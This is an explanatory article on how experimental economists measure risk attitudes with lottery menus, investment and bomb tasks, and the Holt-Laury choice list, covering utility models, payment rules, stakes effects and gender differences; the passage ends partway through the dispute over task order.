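# How experimental economists measure risk attitudes: lottery menus, choice lists and structural models of choice

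## What a risk attitude is and how a lottery reveals it

A risk attitude is a person's tendency to value an uncertain prospect at less, or more, than its average payoff. Since at least the early 1950s, economists have measured it in the laboratory by having people choose among lotteries, now usually for real money, and inferring a number from their choices. The number depends on the lotteries offered, how the experimenter pays, and the theory of choice used to interpret the answers.

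In this literature, a lottery is a set of money prizes, each with a stated probability. One example is a fair coin toss that pays $36 on heads and $4 on tails. Its expected value, the average of the prizes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × $36 + 0.5 × $4 = $20. Someone who played it thousands of times would average close to $20 a toss, but a laboratory subject plays it once, and many subjects would rather have a sure $20, or even somewhat less, than play.

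Suppose an experimenter lowers the sure sum until the subject no longer cares whether she gets the money or the coin toss. That sum is her certainty equivalent. The expected value minus the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, the average income she would give up to avoid the risk. If the coin toss has an expected value of $20 and her certainty equivalent is $16, her risk premium is $4 and she is risk averse. A person with a certainty equivalent of $20 is risk neutral, and one who would turn down a sure $22 to toss the coin is risk loving. These definitions don't depend on why people value the lottery as they do.

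### From a certainty equivalent to a coefficient

To predict from a $4 premium on one coin toss what the same person would do with other prizes or odds, an economist needs a theory. The standard one is expected utility theory (EUT). Under EUT, each prize has a utility, a number for how much the person values having it, and people rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those utilities. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility function is curved, and the person is risk averse because the $16 that heads would add to a sure $20 counts for less than the $16 that tails would take away. Under EUT, a person's risk attitude depends only on the curvature of their utility function.

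Experimenters usually give the curve a specific shape with a single parameter, r:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r) when r ≠ 1, and u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

Here x is the prize in dollars and r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The slope of the curve, x^(−r), is the utility of one more dollar. With r = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same however much someone has won. With r = 0.5, it is worth a third as much to someone who has won $36 as to someone who has won $4, and with r = 1, a ninth as much. The general formula divides by zero at r = 1, so ln x is used there because its slope is 1/x, which equals x^(−r) when r = 1.

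For r = 0.5 the formula reduces to twice the square root of x. The coin toss then offers utilities of 4 and 12, which average 8, and the sure sum with a utility of 8 is $16. The same steps for other values of r give:

| r | Utility of $4 | Utility of $36 | Average utility | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 648 | 328 | $25.61 | −$5.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 36 | 20 | $20 | $0 |
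| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 8 | $16 | $4 |
| 1 | 1.386 | 3.584 | 2.485 | $12 | $8 |

Utilities in different rows have no common scale, so only the last two columns allow a comparison between people. The formula also assumes that certainty equivalents rise in proportion to the prizes. If both prizes are multiplied by ten, so is every certainty equivalent in the table, and a person with r = 0.5 gives up a fifth of the expected value whether the top prize is $36 or $360. This assumption is convenient because one number then describes the person at every scale, but EUT does not require it.

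### Risk aversion without curved utility

A certainty equivalent of $16 implies r = 0.5 only if expected utility theory (EUT) describes the person's choices. Under two rival theories, a person with linear utility can have the same certainty equivalent.

Under rank-dependent utility (RDU), people multiply the utility of each prize by a decision weight, which depends on the prize's probability and its rank from best to worst. A pessimist may know that the coin is fair and still give the worse prize more weight. If she gives $4 a weight of five eighths and $36 a weight of three eighths, the lottery is worth $2.50 + $13.50 = $16 to her, even with no curvature in her utility function.

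Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) applies the same kind of weighting separately to gains and losses around a reference point, and allows losses to weigh more than gains of equal size (loss aversion). If we ignore the weighting, a subject who already thinks of $20 as his sees heads as a gain of $16 and tails as a loss of $16. If losses count double, the toss is worth the average of 16 and −32, which is −8. A sure $16 is a loss of $4, which also counts as −8, so he too is indifferent between $16 and the coin.

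The difference appears when the prizes change. A coin toss for $40 or nothing is worth $10 to the EUT subject with r = 0.5, but $15 to the pessimist and to the loss-averse subject. Risk aversion, meaning a certainty equivalent below the expected value, is therefore distinct from curved utility, and the two coincide only in the special case of EUT. An experimenter who reports r from a single lottery attributes all risk aversion to curvature. To separate the sources, the experimenter needs to ask further questions that vary the probabilities as well as the prizes.

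### Paying for answers

IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* describes economists' usual objection to simply asking people how they would choose, which is that an unpaid subject can misrepresent herself at no cost, whether to impress the experimenter or to flatter her self-image. Paying subjects makes caution costly, since someone who takes a sure $16 over the coin toss gives up $4 of expected earnings.

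Subjects who are paid for their answers may still answer falsely if the payment rules reward it. A procedure is incentive compatible if a subject does best, by her own preferences, when she answers truthfully. A single choice between $16 and the coin toss is incentive compatible if the experimenter gives her whichever she picks. Asking for her lowest selling price and then paying it is not, because she has a reason to ask for more than the lottery is worth to her. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure removes this incentive. The experimenter draws an offer at random and buys the lottery at that price only if the offer is at least as high as her stated price. Her stated price therefore determines whether she sells, but not how much she receives. If the toss is worth $16 to her and she states $22, an offer of $19 leaves her with the lottery when she could have sold it for $3 more than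 it is worth to her. Subjects may not realize that truthful answers serve them best.

Most experiments need more than one answer from each person, but paying for every answer can change how people choose. A subject who has just won $36 may choose differently because she is richer, and a subject who expects to play twenty lotteries can count on good and bad luck to even out. Under the random payment rule, the subject makes all her choices first, and the experimenter then draws one at random and pays her the outcome of that choice only. Since only one choice will count, she should make each as if it were the only one. This reasoning relies on people treating each choice in isolation, which they do not do under some theories of choice. The rule also weakens the incentive to choose carefully. With ten choices, a mistake that would cost $4 in a single paid choice costs 40 cents in expectation.

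### What changes when the money is imaginary

Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, traces their suspicion of unpaid answers to a critique of hypothetical choice menus that Wallis and Friedman published in 1942, and notes that most experimental economists were paying their subjects by the end of the 1950s. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found that every experiment in the journal paid subjects according to performance.

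Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied the level of pay, in tasks from memorising words to trading in markets. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay often reduced the scatter of responses. Choices among gambles can't be scored for performance, because no risk attitude is correct. Three studies found that pay had no effect on risk attitudes. In the studies that did find an effect, playing the gambles for real made people more risk averse, with one exception. Camerer and Hogarth suggested that people like to appear bold and that money partly displaces this motive. Across all tasks, moving from no pay to low pay changed behaviour more often than moving from low pay to high. They had gathered the studies opportunistically and mostly counted results, and they told readers to treat the paper as an informed essay.

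Later writers have often cited the review as showing that pay makes no difference to lottery choices. *To pay or not to pay* (Brañas-Garza, Estepa-Mohedano and colleagues, 2021), for example, includes risky gambles among the tasks that the review found insensitive to incentives. Camerer and Hogarth are partly responsible for this reading, because their introduction lists gambles among the tasks in which higher pay leaves average behaviour much the same. But they also reported the shift towards risk aversion, and their boldest claim was that raising the stakes had not made well-established violations of rational-choice theory disappear. A violation of EUT can persist under real payment even when the average level of risk aversion changes. By Fitzgerald's count, 36 of the reviewed studies compared hypothetical with real stakes, and in 26 of them the typical value of at least one outcome changed.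 Those 26 studies cover all kinds of task, so the count doesn't show how often risk attitudes changed.

Newer experiments disagree about how real payment affects risk aversion. Holt and Laury (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave each subject a menu of lottery choices under a single payment condition. Scaling up real payments made people significantly more risk averse, while scaling up hypothetical payments by the same factor did not. Barreda et al. (2011), using a different task, instead found lower risk aversion with real incentives, and the gap widened as the stakes grew. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical pay among students in Seville or among parents in Honduras and Nigeria. The Seville students made an average of 2.85 safe choices out of five when everyone was paid and 2.77 when nobody was. With only about sixty students in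 each group, however, a true difference of less than half a safe choice could easily have gone unnoticed.

For small stakes and simple questions, hypothetical answers may often be good enough to estimate an average. The case for them is weakest at large stakes, where leaving out the money would save the most. Fitzgerald argues that even when paid and unpaid subjects give the same average answer, hypothetical answers can misstate the effect of a treatment. For example, paid subjects might value the coin toss at $16 under neutral wording and at $14 when the instructions stress the bad outcome, while unpaid subjects say $15 under both. Both groups average $15, but the unpaid data show no effect of the wording. Fitzgerald reanalyzed three recent experiments and found that the usual measure, the difference between paid and unpaid averages, sometimes had the opposite sign to the bias in the treatment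 effect.

### Two routes to a number, and what it is for

The experimenter can turn a subject's choices into numbers in two ways. The first is to put bounds on a single parameter. If a subject prefers the coin toss to a sure $12 but prefers a sure $16 to the coin toss, her certainty equivalent is between $12 and $16 and, according to the table, her r is between 0.5 and 1. The calculation is simple, but it depends on EUT holding, on utility having the assumed form and on the subject making no mistakes. If she then chooses a sure $11 over the coin toss, no value of r fits all her answers.

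The alternative is to estimate a structural model. The experimenter specifies how people value lotteries, leaving r and perhaps decision weights open, adds an assumption about how often they choose the option they value less, and searches for the parameter values that make the whole set of observed choices most probable. The choice of $11 then counts as a probable error rather than a contradiction. The experimental economists Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström argued for this approach in *Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (2008), a long review of both elicitation and estimation. However, the answer now also depends on the assumed form of the errors.

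How precisely risk attitudes need to be measured depends on the use. Experimenters want to control for them when studying something else, such as auctions, where a high bid may reflect fear of losing the item or a misunderstanding of the rules. Labour and development economists want to know whether differences in risk attitude help to explain who saves too little for retirement, who enters which occupation and who hesitates to invest in a new technology. Some of these questions only require ranking people, and an unpaid survey item that asks them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 may be enough. Models of saving and investment need a utility function, and so may a regulator deciding how much a reduction in some danger is worth. IZA World of Labor points out that survey answers are not precise enough to provide one.

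## Choosing one gamble from a menu

In ordered lottery selection, an experimenter can put bounds on r with a single decision. The subject sees a short menu of lotteries, arranged from safe to risky, and chooses one to play for money. An investment task and a game with a hidden bomb work on the same principle, except that the subject sets an amount instead of choosing from a list.

### Binswanger's gambles in rural India

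The design comes from a study of why richer and poorer farmers in the semi-arid villages of Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh ran their farms differently. Poorer farmers might have disliked risk more, or they might have lacked credit and modern inputs, which a government can supply more easily than it can change tastes. Binswanger (1980), in *Attitudes toward Risk*, tried to separate these explanations by offering gambles for real money to 240 households in six villages.

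Each gamble was a coin toss that paid a lower sum on heads and a higher one on tails. The table gives the prizes in rupees, the values of r that would lead someone to choose each gamble, and the percentage of household heads in three villages who chose it at each of four levels of stakes. Binswanger named each level after its sure sum. The prizes shown are for the Rs 50 level, and those at the Rs 0.50 level were a hundredth as large.

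| Heads / tails | Expected value | Implied r | Rs 0.50 | Rs 5 | Rs 50 | Rs 500 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 | above 7.51 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 45 / 95 | 70 | 1.74 to 7.51 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| 40 / 120 | 80 | 0.81 to 1.74 | 28.5 | 25.6 | 34.8 | 51.7 |
| 30 / 150 | 90 | 0.32 to 0.81 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 39.8 | 28.8 |
| 10 / 190 | 100 | 0 to 0.32 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 0 |
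| 0 / 200 | 100 | 0 or below | 18.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 35 / 125 or 20 / 160 | 80 or 90 | none | 10.1 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |

To see where the bounds come from, take 40/120 and 30/150. With r = 0.5, the average utility is 17.28 for 40/120 and 17.72 for 30/150, so the person takes the riskier gamble. With r = 1, utility is logarithmic, and the better of two coin tosses is the one whose prizes have the larger product. The products are 4,800 for 40/120 and 4,500 for 30/150, so this person takes the safer gamble. The two are equally good at the r that solves

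40^(1−r) + 120^(1−r) = 30^(1−r) + 150^(1−r),

which is about 0.81. The same calculation for 30/150 and 10/190 gives 0.32. Under expected utility theory (EUT), someone who picks 30/150 therefore has an r between 0.32 and 0.81.

The gambles 35/125 and 20/160 served as a check on understanding. Each has the same expected value as a safer gamble on the menu, so a risk-averse person should never choose it, and a risk lover would do better with 0/200. Players chose one of these two gambles about one time in ten. Of the 287 people who played every game in the first part of the experiment, a third did so at least once. Binswanger also worried that people might tend to choose gambles near the middle of any menu. In three villages he gave half the players a menu with 35/125 and the other half a menu with 20/160, so that the two menus had different middle gambles. He found no detectable difference between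 the two groups' choices.

Many of the villagers could not read, so Binswanger's team gave each player a photograph of the menu, with coins showing the sums, to keep for the five or six weeks of the experiment. The players had at least a day between most games and could talk their choices over with relatives and friends, as they would a decision about the farm. No gamble could leave them poorer than before. This met the moral objection to having poor people gamble and meant that nobody had to refuse a gamble for lack of cash.

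The stakes rose from trivial sums to large ones. At the Rs 50 level, which 118 household heads played for real money, the riskiest gambles had an expected value of Rs 100, more than an unskilled labourer earned in a month. The answers at the Rs 500 level were hypothetical. Binswanger trusted them, with some caution, because people who had played the Rs 50 game gave hypothetical answers about it that matched their real choices. Their hypothetical answers before playing were much more dispersed.

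People became more cautious as the stakes rose. A third of them chose one of the two riskiest gambles at the lowest stakes, but fewer than a tenth did at the Rs 50 level. If each person's r were constant, they would have picked the same gamble at every level. The stakes always rose over time, but practice doesn't seem to explain the shift, because when players repeated the game at the lowest stakes, they moved slightly towards the riskier gambles.

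Wealth made little difference. Richer players took somewhat more risk at low stakes, but Binswanger found no significant relationship at the Rs 50 level. He concluded that poor farmers were held back by their lack of credit and other resources, not by their tastes. Luck had a clearer effect than wealth. At the Rs 5 level, a player who had won all seven earlier tosses tended towards 10/190, while one with equal wins and losses tended towards 30/150. This is hard to reconcile with treating a choice from the menu as a fixed trait, since earlier tosses carry no information about the next one.

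Binswanger had first tried interviews, in which villagers named the sure income they would accept in place of a hypothetical uncertain one. In Shirapur, one interviewer classified 30 of 33 people as severely or extremely risk averse, but a colleague who later questioned the same people put only 19 in those classes. In neighbouring Kalman, the colleague went first and counted 9 of 29, and the original interviewer then counted 23. When the same two people ran the gambles, Binswanger found no significant difference between their groups. The interviews used income streams with unequal odds, so they may have measured something slightly different, but that does not explain why the two interviewers disagreed about the same villagers.

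The experiment also provides evidence on what x should mean in the utility formula. Many economists define utility over total wealth, including the prize. In that case, an extra Rs 100 should affect risk aversion equally whether it comes as a larger prize or as greater wealth. Binswanger (1981) tested this prediction in *Attitudes Toward Risk*, a companion paper on the theory. Moving from the Rs 5 to the Rs 50 game raised the sure value of the gambles by less than Rs 100. He estimated that wealth would have to rise by more than Rs 10,000 to change risk aversion as much as this move did, even on assumptions chosen to favour the theory. One weakness is that he compared the same people at different stakes but different people at different levels of wealth. Still, the gap is large enough to support the usual practice in this literature of applying the formula to the prize alone.

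### The five gambles of Eckel and Grossman

Most experimenters who use a menu today use a shorter one that Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman introduced in 2002. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) reproduces the original prizes, again with even odds. The bounds on r are calculated as before.

| Prizes | Expected value | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
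| $16 / $16 | $16 | above 2 |
| $24 / $12 | $18 | 0.67 to 2 |
| $32 / $8 | $20 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| $40 / $4 | $22 | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| $48 / $0 | $24 | below 0.20 |

Each step down adds $8 to the better prize and takes $4 from the worse one. Expected value rises with each step, so people who are risk neutral, risk loving or only mildly risk averse all choose $48/$0. Binswanger's menu can separate some of these people, because the step from 10/190 to 0/200 adds risk without adding expected value. Eckel and Grossman's menu has no such step. It also has no gamble that a sensible person would always reject, so the experimenter cannot tell a careful choice from a random one.

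A careless choice loses the subject little money. To someone with r = 0.5, the $32/$8 gamble is worth a sure $18.00, and the gambles on either side of it are worth $17.49 and $17.32. If she chooses a neighboring gamble by mistake, she loses between 50 and 70 cents, but the experimenter records a different range for r.

### Investing part of an endowment

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters published a task in 1997 in which the subject receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to invest, instead of choosing from a menu. With probability 2/3 she loses the amount invested, and with probability 1/3 she keeps it and gains 2.5 times that amount. She keeps whatever she does not invest. Each dollar invested earns about 17 cents on average, so a risk-neutral person should invest the whole sum.

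For a risk-averse person, let the endowment be 1 and the invested share s. She ends up with 1 + 2.5s if she wins and 1 − s if she loses. She should raise s until the extra utility from winning, weighted by its probability, just balances the utility she gives up by losing:

(1/3) × 2.5 × (1 + 2.5s)^(−r) = (2/3) × (1 − s)^(−r).

Rearranging gives (1 + 2.5s) / (1 − s) = 1.25^(1/r). With r = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1.5625, and s is about 0.14. With r = 0.2 it is 3.05, and s is about 0.37.

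Later experimenters often use even odds, with a payment of 2.5 times the investment on a win, so that the net gain is 1.5 times the investment. The same r then leads to a much larger investment:

| r | Share invested, 1/3 chance of winning | Share invested, even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 33% |
| 1 | 7% | 17% |

Raw percentages from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Investing half the endowment implies an r of about 0.15 in the original version and 0.32 in the version with even odds. Investment also responds unevenly to r. In the original version, it falls by 33 percentage points between r = 0.1 and r = 0.2, but by only 7 between r = 0.5 and r = 1. Risk-neutral and risk-loving subjects all invest everything, so researchers cannot use the task to tell them apart.

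Gneezy and Potters designed the task to test the theory of myopic loss aversion, which combines loss aversion with a tendency to judge investments over short periods, in which losses are common. Some subjects chose a bet every round, while others had to fix one bet for three rounds at a time. Those who fixed their bets for three rounds invested more.

Myopic loss aversion can account for this. A single round loses money two times in three, while three rounds with equal bets lose money overall only if all three are lost, which happens 8 times in 27. Suppose a subject has linear utility but weighs losses one and a half times as much as gains. For each dollar she bets per round, a single round is worth −17 cents to her and a block of three is worth +6 cents, so she refuses the single round but accepts the block.

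Harrison and Rutström objected that this pattern does not establish loss aversion, because risk-averse subjects can also produce it under EUT. A subject with r = 0.5 who judges each decision by the income it brings her would invest 14% of her endowment when deciding for one round, but about 39% per round when deciding for three rounds with the same bet in each, because wins and losses partly cancel. The curvature of her utility function alone produces this difference. She must still be myopic, since she would invest much the same under either schedule if she considered her total earnings from the session. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people consider decisions in isolation than that they give losses extra weight.

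### Stopping before the bomb

Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, compare four established tasks with one they devised, the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task. The subject sees a square of 100 boxes on a screen. Ninety-nine are empty and one holds a bomb. After she presses a button, the computer collects one box per second and credits her with 20 cents for each, until she stops it. The experimenter draws a number from 1 to 100 only after she has stopped, to decide which box held the bomb. If she has collected that box, she loses all her earnings from the task.

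The delay avoids a problem with an older game, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which the subject earns money by pumping up a balloon that may burst at any moment. If it bursts, the experimenter never learns when she would have stopped. In the bomb task, the experimenter observes every subject's intended stopping point, and the subject can see how many boxes remain.

A subject who collects k boxes has a probability of (100 − k)/100 of earning 0.2k euros, and otherwise gets nothing. For r below 1, a prize of zero has zero utility, so she should choose the k that makes

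(100 − k) × k^(1−r)

as large as possible. The payment per box has dropped out because it multiplies every option by the same factor. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − r)(100 − k) = k, and therefore

k = 100(1 − r) / (2 − r).

A risk-neutral subject stops at 50 boxes, one with r = 0.5 stops at 33, and a risk lover with r = −1 stops at 67, so this task, unlike the Eckel–Grossman menu, distinguishes degrees of risk loving. It works less well for very cautious people. The best k approaches zero as r approaches 1. When r is 1 or more, the formula cannot rank the choices, because every choice can lead to a prize of zero, which the formula assigns infinitely negative utility. Binswanger's players who chose 40/120 had an r between 0.81 and 1.74, so many of them may have been outside the range that the bomb task can measure.

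Around r = 0.5, one more box changes the estimate of r by about 0.02. This is a much finer scale than a five-row menu gives, but subjects have little reason to choose that carefully. If someone with r = 0.5 collects 43 boxes instead of the optimal 33, the experimenter will record an r of about 0.25. The mistake lowers the lottery's value to her by 17 cents, from €2.96 to €2.79.

### What a single decision leaves open

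These tasks are quick and easy to explain. When an experimenter only needs a rough control for risk attitude, one decision at the end of the session is often enough. In places where few people have been to school, a coin and a photograph are much easier to understand than a table of percentages.

But one decision cannot separate curved utility from pessimism or loss aversion. Two people with linear utility could both choose 30/150 from Binswanger's menu. One is a pessimist who gives the better prize a decision weight of 0.3, which makes 30/150 worth 66 rupees to her and the 40/120 and 10/190 gambles worth 64 each. The other takes the sure 50 rupees as his reference point and weights losses two and a half times as heavily as gains. An experimenter who assumed EUT would infer an r between 0.32 and 0.81 for both.

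Binswanger acknowledged that gambles with even odds could not address how people weigh probabilities, but he saw this as an advantage because it let him study the curvature of utility as if such weighting did not exist. Holding the odds at one half keeps the decision weight constant, but a weight other than one half still affects every choice. The bomb task varies the odds and the prize together, so researchers cannot separate the effects of curvature and probability weighting from one stopping point either.

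The experimenter also cannot tell how firmly a subject holds the preference she has shown. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had students in Bari choose from either the Eckel–Grossman menu or a similar menu of six gambles. The students then recorded the results of 24 unpaid practice rounds with real dice and chose again. Choices moved towards the riskier gambles on the Eckel–Grossman menu, though the statistical evidence was marginal, and showed no systematic change on the six-gamble menu. The correlation between first and last choices was below 0.55 on both menus. These estimates are rough, with only 41 to 47 people per menu. Still, the ranking of students by how much risk they took changed a good deal within one session, either because practice taught them what they preferred or because neither choice was very deliberate.

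### Gender differences depend on the task

Economists and psychologists have often treated it as settled that women are more risk averse than men. Much of the evidence in economics came from the Eckel–Grossman menu and the investment task, where the gap appears in almost every study. In the investment task, men usually invest more than women, by 10 to 15 percent of the endowment.

Filippin and Crosetto asked whether the gap between men and women would also appear with a different method. They collected data from 54 published studies that had used Holt and Laury's menu of lottery choices, with about 7,000 subjects in all. In that menu, the prizes stay the same from row to row and the odds change. Only five of the studies found a significant gap. In the pooled data, women were more risk averse, but only by 0.17 of a standard deviation, compared with an average of 0.55 for the investment task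 and the Eckel–Grossman menu. Earlier work with the bomb task had found no gap.

If a man and a woman are picked at random, the woman will be the more risk averse about 55% of the time with a gap of 0.17 standard deviations, and about 65% of the time with a gap of 0.55. Even the larger gap is therefore of little use in predicting how risk averse any one person is.

Filippin and Crosetto reject the explanation that Holt and Laury's task confuses people and so hides a real difference between men and women. After they excluded subjects with inconsistent answers, choices in that task varied less relative to their average than choices in the other two. The gap also does not seem to arise because the Eckel–Grossman menu and the investment task group risk lovers with risk-neutral people. Holt and Laury's task separates these groups, and women were slightly more cautious across the whole range.

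The Eckel–Grossman menu and the investment task share two remaining features that the bomb task lacks: even odds throughout, and a sure sum that the subject can take. Crosetto and Filippin suspect that the sure sum causes the gender gap. A subject who could have $16 for certain may think of it as already hers and see $48/$0 as a chance of losing $16. If women on average were more averse to such losses, they would choose safer gambles even with the same utility curves as men. When Crosetto and Filippin gave different tasks to separate groups from one population, a gender gap appeared only in the tasks that they considered likely to trigger loss aversion.

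The evidence for this explanation is still thin. Filippin and Crosetto found 15 studies that had added a sure amount to a list with changing odds. A gender gap appeared in 20% of these studies, against about 9% of those using the standard version, but the effect of the sure amount was not significant in the pooled data. The studies also differed from the standard version in other ways, so they were a poor test. Binswanger's menu had both a sure sum and even odds, and at high stakes he found no sign that women took less risk after controlling for schooling and other characteristics. But only 20 of his 240 household heads were women, too few to rule out a gap as large as the one in the Eckel–Grossman studies.

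## The Holt–Laury choice list

A subject who picks one gamble from a menu gives the experimenter a single observation. In a choice list, also called a multiple price list, she chooses between two lotteries in each row, and the experimenter looks for the row where she switches from one to the other. The list that Holt and Laury published in 2002 became the standard. Filippin and Crosetto counted 528 articles that had cited it by January 2013. In 118 of them, the researchers ran a version of the task themselves, often only to control for risk attitudes in an experiment about something else.

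### Ten choices between two lotteries

In every row, the safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the risky option pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and this chance rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Holt and Laury explained the odds as throws of a ten-sided die and did not show subjects the expected values. They paid each subject for one of the ten rows, under the random payment rule.

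| Row | Chance of $2.00 (safe) or $3.85 (risky) | Chance of $1.60 (safe) or $0.10 (risky) | Expected value, safe | Expected value, risky | r at which the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
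| 6 | 60% | 40% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | 20% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

A subject who takes the risky option instead of the safe one raises her higher prize by $1.85 and lowers her lower prize by $1.50. If p is the chance of the higher prize, a risk-neutral person takes the risk when

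p × 1.85 > (1 − p) × 1.50,

which is true once p exceeds about 0.448. She therefore makes four safe choices, in the rows from 10% to 40%, and takes the risky option in the other six.

To put bounds on r, we replace the differences in dollars with differences in utility. The two options are equally good when

p × (3.85^(1−r) − 2.00^(1−r)) = (1 − p) × (1.60^(1−r) − 0.10^(1−r)).

With p = 0.5, the r that solves this equation is about 0.15, and with p = 0.6 it is about 0.41. The more risk averse a person is, the better the odds she needs before she takes the risk. Someone who makes five safe choices has turned down the risky option at 50% and accepted it at 60%, so her r is between about 0.15 and 0.41. Fewer than four safe choices indicate risk loving, which the Eckel–Grossman menu and the investment task cannot detect. The last row is a choice between a certain $3.85 and a certain $2.00, and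 only checks that the subject has understood the task.

Mistakes cost little at these stakes. For someone with r = 0.3, the safe option in row 5 is worth about 21 cents more than the risky one. Since row 5 has a one in ten chance of determining her payment, choosing the risky option costs her about 2 cents in expectation.

### Multiplying the prizes by up to 90

Holt and Laury recruited 212 people at three American universities. Of the first 175, about half were undergraduates, a third were MBA students and the rest were business school faculty. All of them began with the list above, for real money. They then filled in a list with every prize multiplied by 20. Some did this for hypothetical prizes, some for real ones and some for each in turn. They finished by repeating the original list. The other 37 people went through the full sequence, with the large prizes set at 50 or 90 times the original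 ones. To stop earlier winnings from affecting the high-stakes choices, Holt and Laury asked subjects to give up what they had earned on the first list before playing for the larger real prizes, and everyone agreed. People in the 90-times sessions earned $226 on average, and one left with $391.65.

The table gives the percentage of subjects who made each number of safe choices in the sessions with low and 20-times prizes.

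| Safe choices | Implied r | Original prizes, real | 20 times, hypothetical | 20 times, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | below −0.95 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.14 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | −0.14 to 0.15 | 26 | 29 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26 | 16 | 19 |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
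| 9 or 10 | above 1.37 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Two-thirds of these subjects made more than four safe choices even at the original prizes, although many economists had assumed that people would be close to risk neutral over a few dollars. When the real prizes were 20 times as large, four-fifths did, and the average rose from 5.2 safe choices to 6.0. The average was 6.8 at 50 times the original prizes and 7.2 at 90 times, where the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who faced that last list chose the safe option in every row except the final one, where the risky option could no longer pay $9.

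Hypothetical prizes had no such effect, and the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 safe choices at all three scales. Of the 93 people who filled in the 20-times list for both real and hypothetical prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. These subjects did not foresee how cautious they would be with large sums at stake.

As in Binswanger's villages, the rise in caution is inconsistent with a constant r, which predicts the same choices at every scale. One alternative is constant absolute risk aversion, with utility −exp(−ax), under which a person demands the same premium for a given gamble however much money she already has. This form overstates the rise in caution. With a = 0.2, it predicts about the right number of safe choices at the original prizes, five, but it predicts nine at 20 times those prizes, where the actual average was six.

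Holt and Laury therefore estimated a form that combines the two:

U(x) = (1 − exp(−a x^(1−r))) / a.

Relative risk aversion is then r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r), which rises with the prize if a is positive. Their estimates of r = 0.269 and a = 0.029 imply a relative risk aversion of about 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180. The curve fits the average choices closely from a few dollars to several hundred, but the estimates depend on the assumption that everyone has the same utility function and on a particular form for the errors.

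Binswanger had found that luck in earlier games made people bolder. Holt and Laury saw no sign of this when their subjects returned to the original list. Of the 46 people who had just won $77, 21 made the same number of safe choices as at the start, 14 made fewer and 11 made more.

### The dispute over the order of the tasks

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, all participants who completed the high-stakes list with real money had already completed the original list, and many had also completed a hypothetical one. In a comment on the paper, Harrison, Johnson, McInnes and Rutström (2005) pointed out that the extra caution might therefore come from experience with the task rather than from the size of the prizes.

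Holt and Laury had a partial defence, because subjects who returned to the original list at the end chose much as they had at the beginning. But those subjects may have wanted to be consistent, and they already had their high-stakes winnings. The further rise in risk aversion from 20 to 50 times the original prizes could also be partly due to order, if experience has a stronger effect when the stakes are higher.

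To separate the two effects, Harrison, Johnson and colleagues ran the task with 178 people at the University of South Carolina. One group of 123 filled in the original list and then a list with prizes ten times as large. The other 55 saw only the list with larger prizes. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated an average r of 0.37 on the original list, 0.57 for people who saw only the larger prizes and 0.74 for people who saw the larger prizes after the original list. Of the increase from 0.37 to 0.74, 0.20 is due to the stakes and 0.17 to the order. The researchers accepted that risk aversion rises with the stakes, but concluded that a design like Holt and Laury's makes the effect look nearly twice as large as it is.

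Holt and Laury replied with a new experiment on 216 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Forty-eight of them filled in the original list and then the 20-times list, both for real money. The others filled in one list each, in four groups, one for each combination of scale and real or hypothetical payment. The table compares the average numbers of safe choices with those from the earlier experiments.

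| Experiment and condition | Original prizes | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three universities, 2002: real, low stakes first | 5.2 | | 6.0 |
| South Carolina: real, low stakes first | 5.3 | 6.4 | |
| South Carolina: real, one list only | | 6.0 | |
| Virginia: real, low stakes first | 6.1 | | 7.1 |
| Virginia: real, one list only | 5.7 | | 6.7 |
| Virginia: hypothetical, one list only | 5.6 | | 5.7 |

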